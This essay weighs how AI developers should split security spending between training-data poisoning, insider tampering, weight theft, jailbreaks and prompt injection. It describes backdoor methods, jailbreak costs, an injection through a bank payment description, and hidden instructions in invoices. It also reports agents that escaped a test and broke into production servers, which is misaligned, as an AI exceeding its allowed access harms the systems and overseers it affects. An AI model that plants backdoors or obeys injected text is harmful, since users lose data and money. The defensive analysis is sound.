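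Poisoning lowered the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, from 42.9 to 38.1 per cent. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9 per cent and left the backdoor intact. On a second test the poisoned model ended up scoring higher than the clean one, so a user comparing the two might well choose it. The larger model's SWE-bench score fell from 54.3 to 47.4 per cent and stayed there, largely because it ran out of time on more tasks. Fine-tuning took one data-centre graphics chip and the reinforcement learning took four, so computing power is not much of a barrier.

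At the highest dose, the attack in *Kerkoporta* used about 1,200 poisoned post-training examples. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data and needed about 500,000 documents to reach a 92.7 per cent success rate on a model of similar size. They counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked, whereas *Kerkoporta* measured success on each attempt. An attacker with access to post-training can therefore plant a more reliable backdoor with far less text.

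However, 1,200 examples is about a third of the poisoned and clean tasks combined, or a quarter if the clean twins are included. About 240 examples failed to produce a working backdoor in new repositories, although 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. An employee who slips a few dozen examples into a dataset that colleagues review probably would not get results like these. Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls all the training data and the training method, then publishes the finished model for others to download. An insider would need similar control over a whole training job. The backdoor also depended on the model mentioning the trigger in its written reasoning, which a developer might notice. When the team removed those passages from the poisoned examples, the success rate in new repositories fell to 1 per cent or less.

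Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Three of the group also worked on *Kerkoporta*.

The other study, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), used almost no training data. It altered a handful of neurons, the small computing units inside a model, chosen because they have almost no effect on its normal output. The altered neurons stay inactive until a trigger appears, then make the model write a short command. In a model with 8 billion parameters, seven altered neurons produced the command in at least 98.8 per cent of tests with the trigger and never in tests without it. The researchers needed only 23 example tasks to set the neurons. In a model with 27 billion parameters,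 the same number of examples gave a success rate of 51 per cent, and about 2,400 examples raised it to 83.7 per cent.

The command can fetch and run a longer program, as in the attack by Hu and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues name an employee with write access to the weights as the main concern for companies that build their own models. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would also provide the necessary access, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

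The attack is easier to prevent than to find afterwards. A detector that had no clean copy for comparison caught 91.4 per cent of altered models but also flagged 9.7 per cent of unaltered ones. A developer that keeps the original weights can compare them with the current ones. Checksums help for the same reason, but only against changes made after the developer records the checksum. If an insider edits the weights before then, the checksum will match the tampered version.

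### Who has the access

Ordinary staff have the most direct access, but it varies widely by role. A researcher who runs post-training jobs can alter the data those jobs use, while an engineer on the deployment team may be able to replace the model without seeing how it was trained. The developer can limit what each employee can do alone, for example by requiring a second person to approve changes.

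Such rules work less well against executives, who can order a change, tell staff that it is legitimate, or waive the review. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists AI company executives and hostile states among those a secretly loyal model might serve. Defending against executives requires reviewers they cannot overrule, or evidence that outsiders can check.

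An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group has the same permissions as any other employee, plus the recruiter's money and technical help. The recruiter can prepare the tampered model elsewhere and ask the employee only to install it, so it can choose employees for their access and pay others for the expertise.

Data vendors write or grade the examples used in post-training. A corrupt vendor can poison its own deliveries, but it usually can't see the rest of the dataset or test the unfinished model, so it can target an attack much less precisely than an employee can. But one vendor may serve several developers, so a single recruit there could reach more than one model.

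A thief with stolen credentials can do whatever the account allows. He may not know the company's procedures as well as the account's owner does, but he can work from abroad, and background checks on employees won't find him.

Davidson also counts misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards for the test. Hugging Face hosts models that other people download, so an intruder with write access there could in principle tamper with models used by many organisations.

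### Documented cases

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best-known insider to face prosecution. Early in 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and software in Google's data centres. On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the verdict on trade secrets but acquitted Ding of espionage. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, as reported in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing against the rest of the conviction. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him,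 according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

The changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were breaches of integrity. In February 2025 users found an undisclosed instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

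On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and monitor the chatbot around the clock. This was tampering from inside, though xAI did not publicly establish a motive. It was also a model swap under Davidson's definition, because the public was using a version with a prompt the company had not approved.

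Both changes to Grok cost almost nothing to make and reached the public at once. Users noticed them quickly because the first was readable text and the second made the chatbot behave strangely in public. The changes show that a leading company can guard a prompt poorly, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could replace the company's model weights.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports a case that is harder to classify, in which a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which users in July 2025 saw searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said the model had worked out who made it and tried to match the company's views. If so, nobody had stolen the model, sabotaged it or even given it a hidden instruction.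 Users were still getting answers shaped by an interest that nobody had disclosed to them.

Known problems at data suppliers include careless handling as well as crime. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had kept thousands of pages of project documents on its work for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open the documents and could edit some of them. Business Insider reported no sign of a breach.

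Stolen credentials are a more common starting point for attacks on software companies. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents. After a developer installed either one, starting Python triggered a program that stole the machine's credentials for cloud and software-building services. A thief could use those credentials to alter whatever the services build, so this kind of theft can be the first step towards sabotage.

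### What it costs to recruit someone

The price of recruiting an employee may be the attacker's least certain cost. Banerjee and Aarne do not estimate it, and the $1 million ceiling on RAND's OC3 grade cannot be used instead because it applies to the budget of a whole criminal operation.

In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, the FBI arrested Kriuchkov, and he later pleaded guilty. The offer gives only a rough idea of what it costs to recruit an insider, because it is a single case and it failed. A well-paid engineer at an AI company might want more, while someone with a grievance or a political cause might act without payment.

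The recruiter also risks being reported by people who refuse. If one approach in five succeeds and he pays only the person who accepts, he spends $1 million on the bribe but leaves four people who could report him. If each of them has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is about 6 per cent (both rates are invented). The risk of exposure may therefore deter a recruiter more than the cost of the bribe.

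### Objections

Few people have the access an insider attack requires, so a company with a few hundred trusted employees may see no attempts for years. Suppose that 500 people can alter a model and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year (both numbers are invented). The chance of at least one attempt is then about 5 per cent. If the company cuts the number of people with access to 50, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. The rarity of attempts is a sound objection to putting insiders first, but the company can reduce the risk by removing permissions that people don't use, which costs little compared with screening trillions of words.

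Insiders also risk being punished personally. Ding faced a criminal trial, whereas someone who plants text on the web may never be identified. That risk should deter most employees, but it does much less to deter a foreign intruder using an employee's account or an executive who can present the change as a business decision.

The harder objection to answer is that the criminal cases here concern theft, so a company that bases its budget on past cases would protect its secrets before it worried about sabotage. Banerjee replies that victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to advertise. That is plausible, but it applies to theft as well, and a company cannot use unreported attacks to decide how much to spend. The Grok cases are better evidence that insiders tamper with models, although they involved prompts and led to no known lasting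 change to the weights.

A successful theft of a model's weights does not prove that the thief could have sabotaged the model. A developer can let hundreds of researchers read the weights while allowing very few to change the version that customers use. Restricting who can change that version does not stop the other researchers from copying the weights.

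## The case for defending the model weights first

Supporters of protecting the weights first argue that someone who copies them can run the model the same day to check the copy, and the developer can't take it back, whereas someone who plants a backdoor may wait a year to learn whether it worked, and the developer may still find and remove it. They add that many of the controls that keep out thieves also hinder saboteurs, so money spent on preventing theft also gives some protection against sabotage.

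However, the attacker has that certainty only after stealing the weights. When estimating what an attempt is worth, the attacker still has to multiply the value of the weights by the chance of getting them.

### How a stolen copy helps other attacks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends that developers block malicious queries and limit how many queries each account can make. A thief who runs his own copy of a model avoids both restrictions, along with the developer's monitoring. Suppose one jailbreak attempt in 10,000 works and the developer closes an account after 100 suspicious attempts (both numbers are invented). An attacker using the developer's service would need about 100 accounts for each success. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, so 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each on a stolen copy would cost less than $50.

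The weights also let a thief search more effectively for prompts that produce forbidden answers. He can calculate how a small change to a prompt would alter the probability of such an answer, and improve the prompt step by step. He can also study what happens inside the model when it refuses a request. The prompts he finds may still fail against the developer's product, because content filters are often separate programs that he hasn't stolen.

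A stolen copy could also help an attacker poison training data. Banerjee describes experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model transmits a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Researchers at Anthropic prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This works only if both models share the same base model, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider. A thief who has the base model could make a harmful version of it and use that version to generate data that looks harmless to filters, but he would still have to get the developer to train on that data.

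### Permission to read and permission to change

An attacker who wants to steal a model needs read access to its weights and a way to get them out. Tampering with the model requires write access, but the attacker may have to move very little data.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If they occupied 2 terabytes and the servers holding them could send out only 1 megabyte per second (both numbers are invented), copying them would take 23 days. RAND recommends building such a limit into the hardware to stop state attackers. Some of its experts thought this would prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. Even if the limit prevented theft, it would not stop the sabotage that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated, which altered only seven neurons.

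Other controls work against both thieves and saboteurs. RAND recommends that several people approve sensitive actions, and that staff use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. If the developer applies the same rules to changes, one recruited insider or one stolen password can do much less damage. Frequently comparing the servers with a known good configuration can also reveal that an intruder has altered their software. A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June puts theft and malicious modification of the weights in the same category of "critical safety incident".

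These controls do nothing about poisoned web pages, which enter the training data before there are any weights to protect.

### RAND's 38 ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. The rest came from national security agencies, the security industry and the study of insider threats. Using these interviews and records of past attacks, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could contribute to stealing the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. The categories range from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

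The researchers scored each vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on how feasible it was for each of the five grades of attacker. Eight vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company needs to consider those eight only if it worries about foreign intelligence services as well as criminals.

The scores differ from the chance of stealing a model. They assume a target with only basic security, and they count an attack as a success if it directly helps the thief, even if he doesn't reach the weights. For illustration, a theft that takes three steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, succeeds only 22 per cent of the time. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so using them as *p* in the attacker's sum would count the cost and the penalty twice.

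The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk. They disagreed more about what states can do and how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted a developer must cut that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND then set out five security levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
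|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Copy-resistant software, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
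| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In 2024 the researchers judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

They also warned that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A single forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server can make the other defences useless. Because attackers shift to weaker points, a developer that puts the weights first has to pay for a whole programme of defences before it gets much protection from capable attackers.

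The study left out poisoning, so it cannot show that theft is a bigger risk. But it gives a reason to think that money spent on protecting the weights is well spent. RAND chose the weights partly because they are easier to protect than training data, much of which comes from public sources the company does not control. Most people who use a model in their work also don't need a copy of the weights, so the company can limit who has one.

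### The security that companies have today

Leading AI companies have reached roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models. If so, they should be able to stop most criminal syndicates and insiders but not a determined state. This is an outside estimate, and the companies describe their own security less precisely. Anthropic says it is highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but outsiders cannot tell from this what protection the company has in place.

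The article *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models, because criminals who stole one might publish it. It says that real assurance of safety would take SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 on its own, partly because less careful competitors are forcing it to hurry.

Frontier weights have leaked, though no theft from a leading developer's own servers appears to be publicly confirmed. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders.

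Other reported breaches did not reach the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then in limited release. Access to a model is much less valuable than a copy, because the developer can cut off access once it notices the breach.

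The public record probably understates what states have done. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What the weights are worth, and for how long

One way to estimate the value of stolen weights is to calculate the cost of training the same model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that training most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour (both numbers are invented, but realistic for a common data-centre chip). 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. RAND cites reported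 training costs of the same order of magnitude for two older models, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief without the developer's expertise saves more than that, because he also avoids paying for data, researchers and failed experiments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, so the figure is far too high an estimate of one model's worth.

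Better training methods quickly reduce the value of a stolen model. In a LessWrong discussion prompted by the disclosure about Claude (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov guessed that methods that became available in 2026 make a given amount of computing about three times as effective. If he is right, a model that cost $140 million to train with the old methods would cost about $47 million to match with the new ones, so stealing it would save a thief about two-thirds less.

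Stolen models also fall behind the frontier faster than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. At that pace, a lead that once lasted a year now lasts a little over six months.

How long a stolen model stays valuable also depends on which model the thief takes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training, and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A thief who took Fable 5.2 would already be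 behind Anthropic. Taking the November model would give the thief a stronger model than Anthropic's customers have.

A capable thief can slow a stolen model's loss of value by doing further post-training. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Most of the improvement must therefore have come after pretraining. A state laboratory with good researchers might make similar gains from a stolen model without repeating pretraining, the most expensive part of the work, but a criminal gang probably couldn't.

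Falling behind newer models also matters less for some uses of a stolen model than for others. The stolen model has no commercial value once anyone can download an equally good one for free, but if it can help someone build a weapon, it will still be able to do so in five years.

If better methods account for most of the progress, a spy may prefer to steal the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such insights, and a person can pass on some of the insights in a brief conversation. A laboratory with enough chips could use a stolen insight in every model it trains afterwards. Limits on copying terabytes of data would not prevent this kind of theft.

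### Distillation, a cheaper substitute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one many questions and trains on the answers. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $100,000. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, and the developer doesn't get the original's weights to study, but distillation doesn't require breaking in anywhere.

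Distillation, which RAND included among its 38 attack vectors, has since become the subject of a diplomatic dispute. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) reports that American companies have complained to the authorities, and that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Developers can detect and block some distillation. Martindale suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that stopping a company from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder. Security flaws can make distillation even cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. These traces, the working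 a model produces before it answers, can teach another model more than the answers alone.

A cheap substitute makes theft less attractive to a commercial rival. Suppose, using invented figures, that stealing the weights costs $10 million, succeeds one time in ten and saves the thief $140 million. Leaving penalties aside, the expected payoff is $4 million. Suppose also that distillation costs $5 million including the training, succeeds nine times in ten and produces a weaker model worth $40 million. Its expected payoff is $31 million, so the rival would choose distillation. If the developer then cut distillation's success rate to one in ten, its expected payoff would fall to a loss of $1 million, and theft would become the better choice. A campaign against distillation could therefore lead to more attempts to steal the weights.

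Distillation is a poor substitute for stealing the weights when an intelligence service wants to find flaws in a particular model. An imitation may refuse different requests and fail in different ways, so the service still has a reason to steal the original.

### Has AI made breaking in cheaper?

RAND scored its attack vectors in 2024, before AI systems could do much hacking on their own. That had changed by July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, broke into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

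The attack suggests that finding a way into an ordinary company has become cheaper, but a single incident doesn't show how much the cost of stealing weights from a well-defended one has fallen. The savings would probably help criminals more than states. If AI cut the price of the $500,000 browser exploit in RAND's example to $50,000 (an invented figure), a syndicate with $1 million could buy 20 instead of two. A state that already has a stock of exploits would save much less.

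Cheaper break-ins also strengthen the case for protecting integrity, since an intruder who gets in can tamper as well as steal.

### Banerjee's reply

Banerjee accepts that RAND made a strong case for keeping the weights confidential, but he argues that a developer could do so perfectly and still release a compromised model. In his scenario, foreign operatives learn how the data filters work and then publish poisoned code, so they never need to copy the weights. He thinks protecting the training data matters most for integrity.

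He is right that preventing theft is not enough, but a developer with almost no security would probably still gain more by starting with access controls that hinder both thieves and saboteurs than with a new system for tracking training data. Once those controls are in place, spending more on secrecy alone does less to protect the model from sabotage. Hardware limits on output, for example, make the weights harder to remove but no harder to alter.

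The two aims can diverge most clearly at companies that publish their weights. RAND acknowledges that these companies have no reason to guard against copying after release. Their users still need to know that nobody poisoned the model in training or tampered with the copy they downloaded.

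## The case for defending models in use first

An attacker who weighs costs and gains should prefer a route that is cheap, works quickly and lets him check the result. Anyone with an account or a web page can attack a model in use today, often see within seconds whether the attempt worked, and try again if it didn't. Supporters of defending models in use first also argue that these attacks already cause losses. There is good evidence that the attacks are cheap, but much less on how much victims have lost.

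### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that a jailbreak tends to produce material that could harm the public, while a prompt injection usually harms the user, for example by leaking private data, deleting files or sending emails in the user's name.

Prompt injection is called indirect when the attacker's instructions reach the model through a web page, email or document. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, for example to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules. Direct injection overlaps heavily with jailbreaking. Indirect injection worries companies more, because the attacker needs no account with them and the user does nothing wrong.

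### Many quick attempts or one slow one

In the invented example near the start, corpus poisoning cost $10,000 per attempt and succeeded 2 per cent of the time. An attacker therefore needs 50 attempts on average, costing $500,000 in total, and may wait six months to a year for the result of each. If a prompt injection costs 10 cents per attempt and works one time in 1,000 (also invented figures), a success costs $100 on average and takes about 17 hours at one attempt per minute.

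However, the poisoner pays only once for a backdoor he can use against any number of targets, while the attacker who uses injection pays again for each one. At these prices, poisoning is cheaper per target once there are more than 5,000. A developer can also patch the method that the injection relies on, forcing the attacker to find a new one.

Quick feedback saves attackers time and also raises their chance of success. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original tests of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of the defences are designed to keep the model focused on the user's task. A fixed list of known attacks got past them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search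 that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. In an online contest with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other.

The experiment doesn't show what a successful attack costs, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defence could withstand a determined attack at all. They mention that one older automated method sends the model 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 tokens. That method needs the weights, so it suits a thief with a stolen copy. If each query used 1,000 tokens (an invented length), the attack would cost the thief about $1,300 at RAND's 2024 running cost of half a cent per thousand tokens. Expert humans routinely do better than such methods.

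### The price of a jailbreak

One way to price a jailbreak is by the expert time it takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, to get each system to help with biological misuse. The first system took an expert 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. At $200 an hour (an invented rate), the price would rise from about $33 to more than $1,400.

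The improvement was narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Safeguards also did not improve automatically as models became more capable. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into defence. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

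In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, built software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. Its estimate assumes the attacker already has this software.

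| Model (July 2026) | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. Expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, according to FAR.AI. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before release, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. A skilled attacker may therefore find a universal jailbreak for a few thousand dollars in wages when an amateur with automated tools can't find one for $14,000.

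OpenAI has since strengthened the model as well as the filters around it. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bug bounties, which developers pay to people who report flaws, are another guide to price. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of their biological safeguards. In February of that year, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a new set of filters. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and four got through all eight levels. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' time. A criminal buyer might value a jailbreak quite differently than a developer does.

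Raising the price of jailbreaking one model may just send attackers to another. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any model that is good enough, so a $14,000 jailbreak of Fable 5 is worth buying only if Fable 5 can do something that Grok 4.5 can't. Attackers can also use models with published weights, because they can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off any filters. A developer that spends heavily on preventing jailbreaks protects its own reputation, but the public gains much less until other developers catch up.

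With prompt injection, by contrast, the victim has already chosen the model, so an attacker who wants a particular company's files has to defeat whichever model that company uses. Better resistance therefore protects the developer's customers even if its competitors do nothing.

### How often prompt injection works

Some developers now publish success rates for prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes results for 14 models on a test called ART. Digital Applied (2026) reports the Fable 5 card's figures on attacks against coding agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

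| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | ART | 1 | 0.6% |
| Mythos Preview | ART | 100 | 4.8% |
| Weakest Gemini model | ART | 100 | 75.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so only results from the same test are comparable. Even so, the results show that the choice of model matters a great deal and that Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2026. When an agent operated a computer, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 to 20 per cent of the time against Opus 4.6 and about 0.4 per cent of the time against Mythos Preview.

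In the ART results for Mythos Preview, attacks succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time with one attempt and 4.8 per cent of the time with 100. If each attempt had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of success, the second figure would be 45 per cent. Apparently, most situations in the test resist almost every attack, while a few are weak. An attacker therefore gains more by trying many different targets than by trying the same one repeatedly, which suits someone who can send the same email to thousands of companies.

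Opus 5 did better still as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. But if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent would still be consistent with that result (a standard approximation divides 3 by the number of trials). Real attackers can also invent methods that the test doesn't include. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

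A developer needs to budget separately for defending against prompt injection by outsiders and malicious requests from users, because a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of agents without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

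### Pages planted for a model to read

A web page planted for a model to read while answering can work on the day the attacker publishes it, because it doesn't have to enter the training data first. One page may be enough if the right agent opens it, compared with 20,000 for corpus poisoning. That page would cost $10 at the invented price used earlier.

The difficulty is getting the right agent to open the page. A search tool may rank it too low for any model to see, or the victim may never ask a relevant question. Attackers can avoid this by sending the text directly to the victim. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test on a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions,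 the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the banking app.

Sending €0.02 to each of a million customers would cost €20,000. That is well within a criminal syndicate's budget, though a million similar payments might attract the bank's attention. The attack would also work only on customers who consulted the assistant and believed the message. A security company that sells protection for AI agents ran the test as a demonstration and helped the bank address the flaw.

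Planted pages can work without instructions, by stating falsehoods that the model repeats. State propaganda sites can use this method, and so can companies promoting their products. A filter that looks for instructions won't catch an ordinary-looking article that is false.

The same web page can serve as both a prompt injection and an attempt at corpus poisoning, since a crawler may collect it while agents are reading it. The attacker gets the chance to poison the corpus at no extra cost. Removing the page stops agents from reading it but doesn't remove copies from old crawls or undo training on them.

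### Attempts, demonstrations and losses

Security companies have found plenty of real attempts. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of all the prompts it observed. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and a detection doesn't mean that the attack worked, but the figure suggests that attempts are now routine.

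At least some of the attackers want money. Zscaler, another security company, found live websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks.

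On 22 October 2026 the email security firm Sublime Security observed a campaign that combined prompt injection with ordinary invoice fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company and offered a 10 per cent discount for quick payment. The emails mainly targeted financial controllers, but they also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent that read them. Adding those instructions cost the fraudsters almost nothing, so the method could be profitable even if it rarely worked. The campaign is evidence that criminals are trying prompt injection, but not that an agent helped them get paid.

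Researchers have demonstrated more serious damage. In April 2025 Invariant Labs showed that a malicious add-on could make an assistant send a user's entire WhatsApp history to a stranger. VentureBeat reports that the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal confidential files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, within days of its launch. Four teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). These demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks are possible, but the researchers chose favourable conditions and, unlike criminals, didn't have to turn access into money.

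Another demonstrated attack costs the victim money without earning the attacker anything, so a thief has no use for it, but a competitor or vandal might. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes how the attack made agents call tools over and over, which raised the cost of a query to as much as 658 times the normal amount. The agents still completed their tasks, so users might not notice anything wrong. If a query normally costs 5 cents (an invented price), the worst case would cost $32.90.

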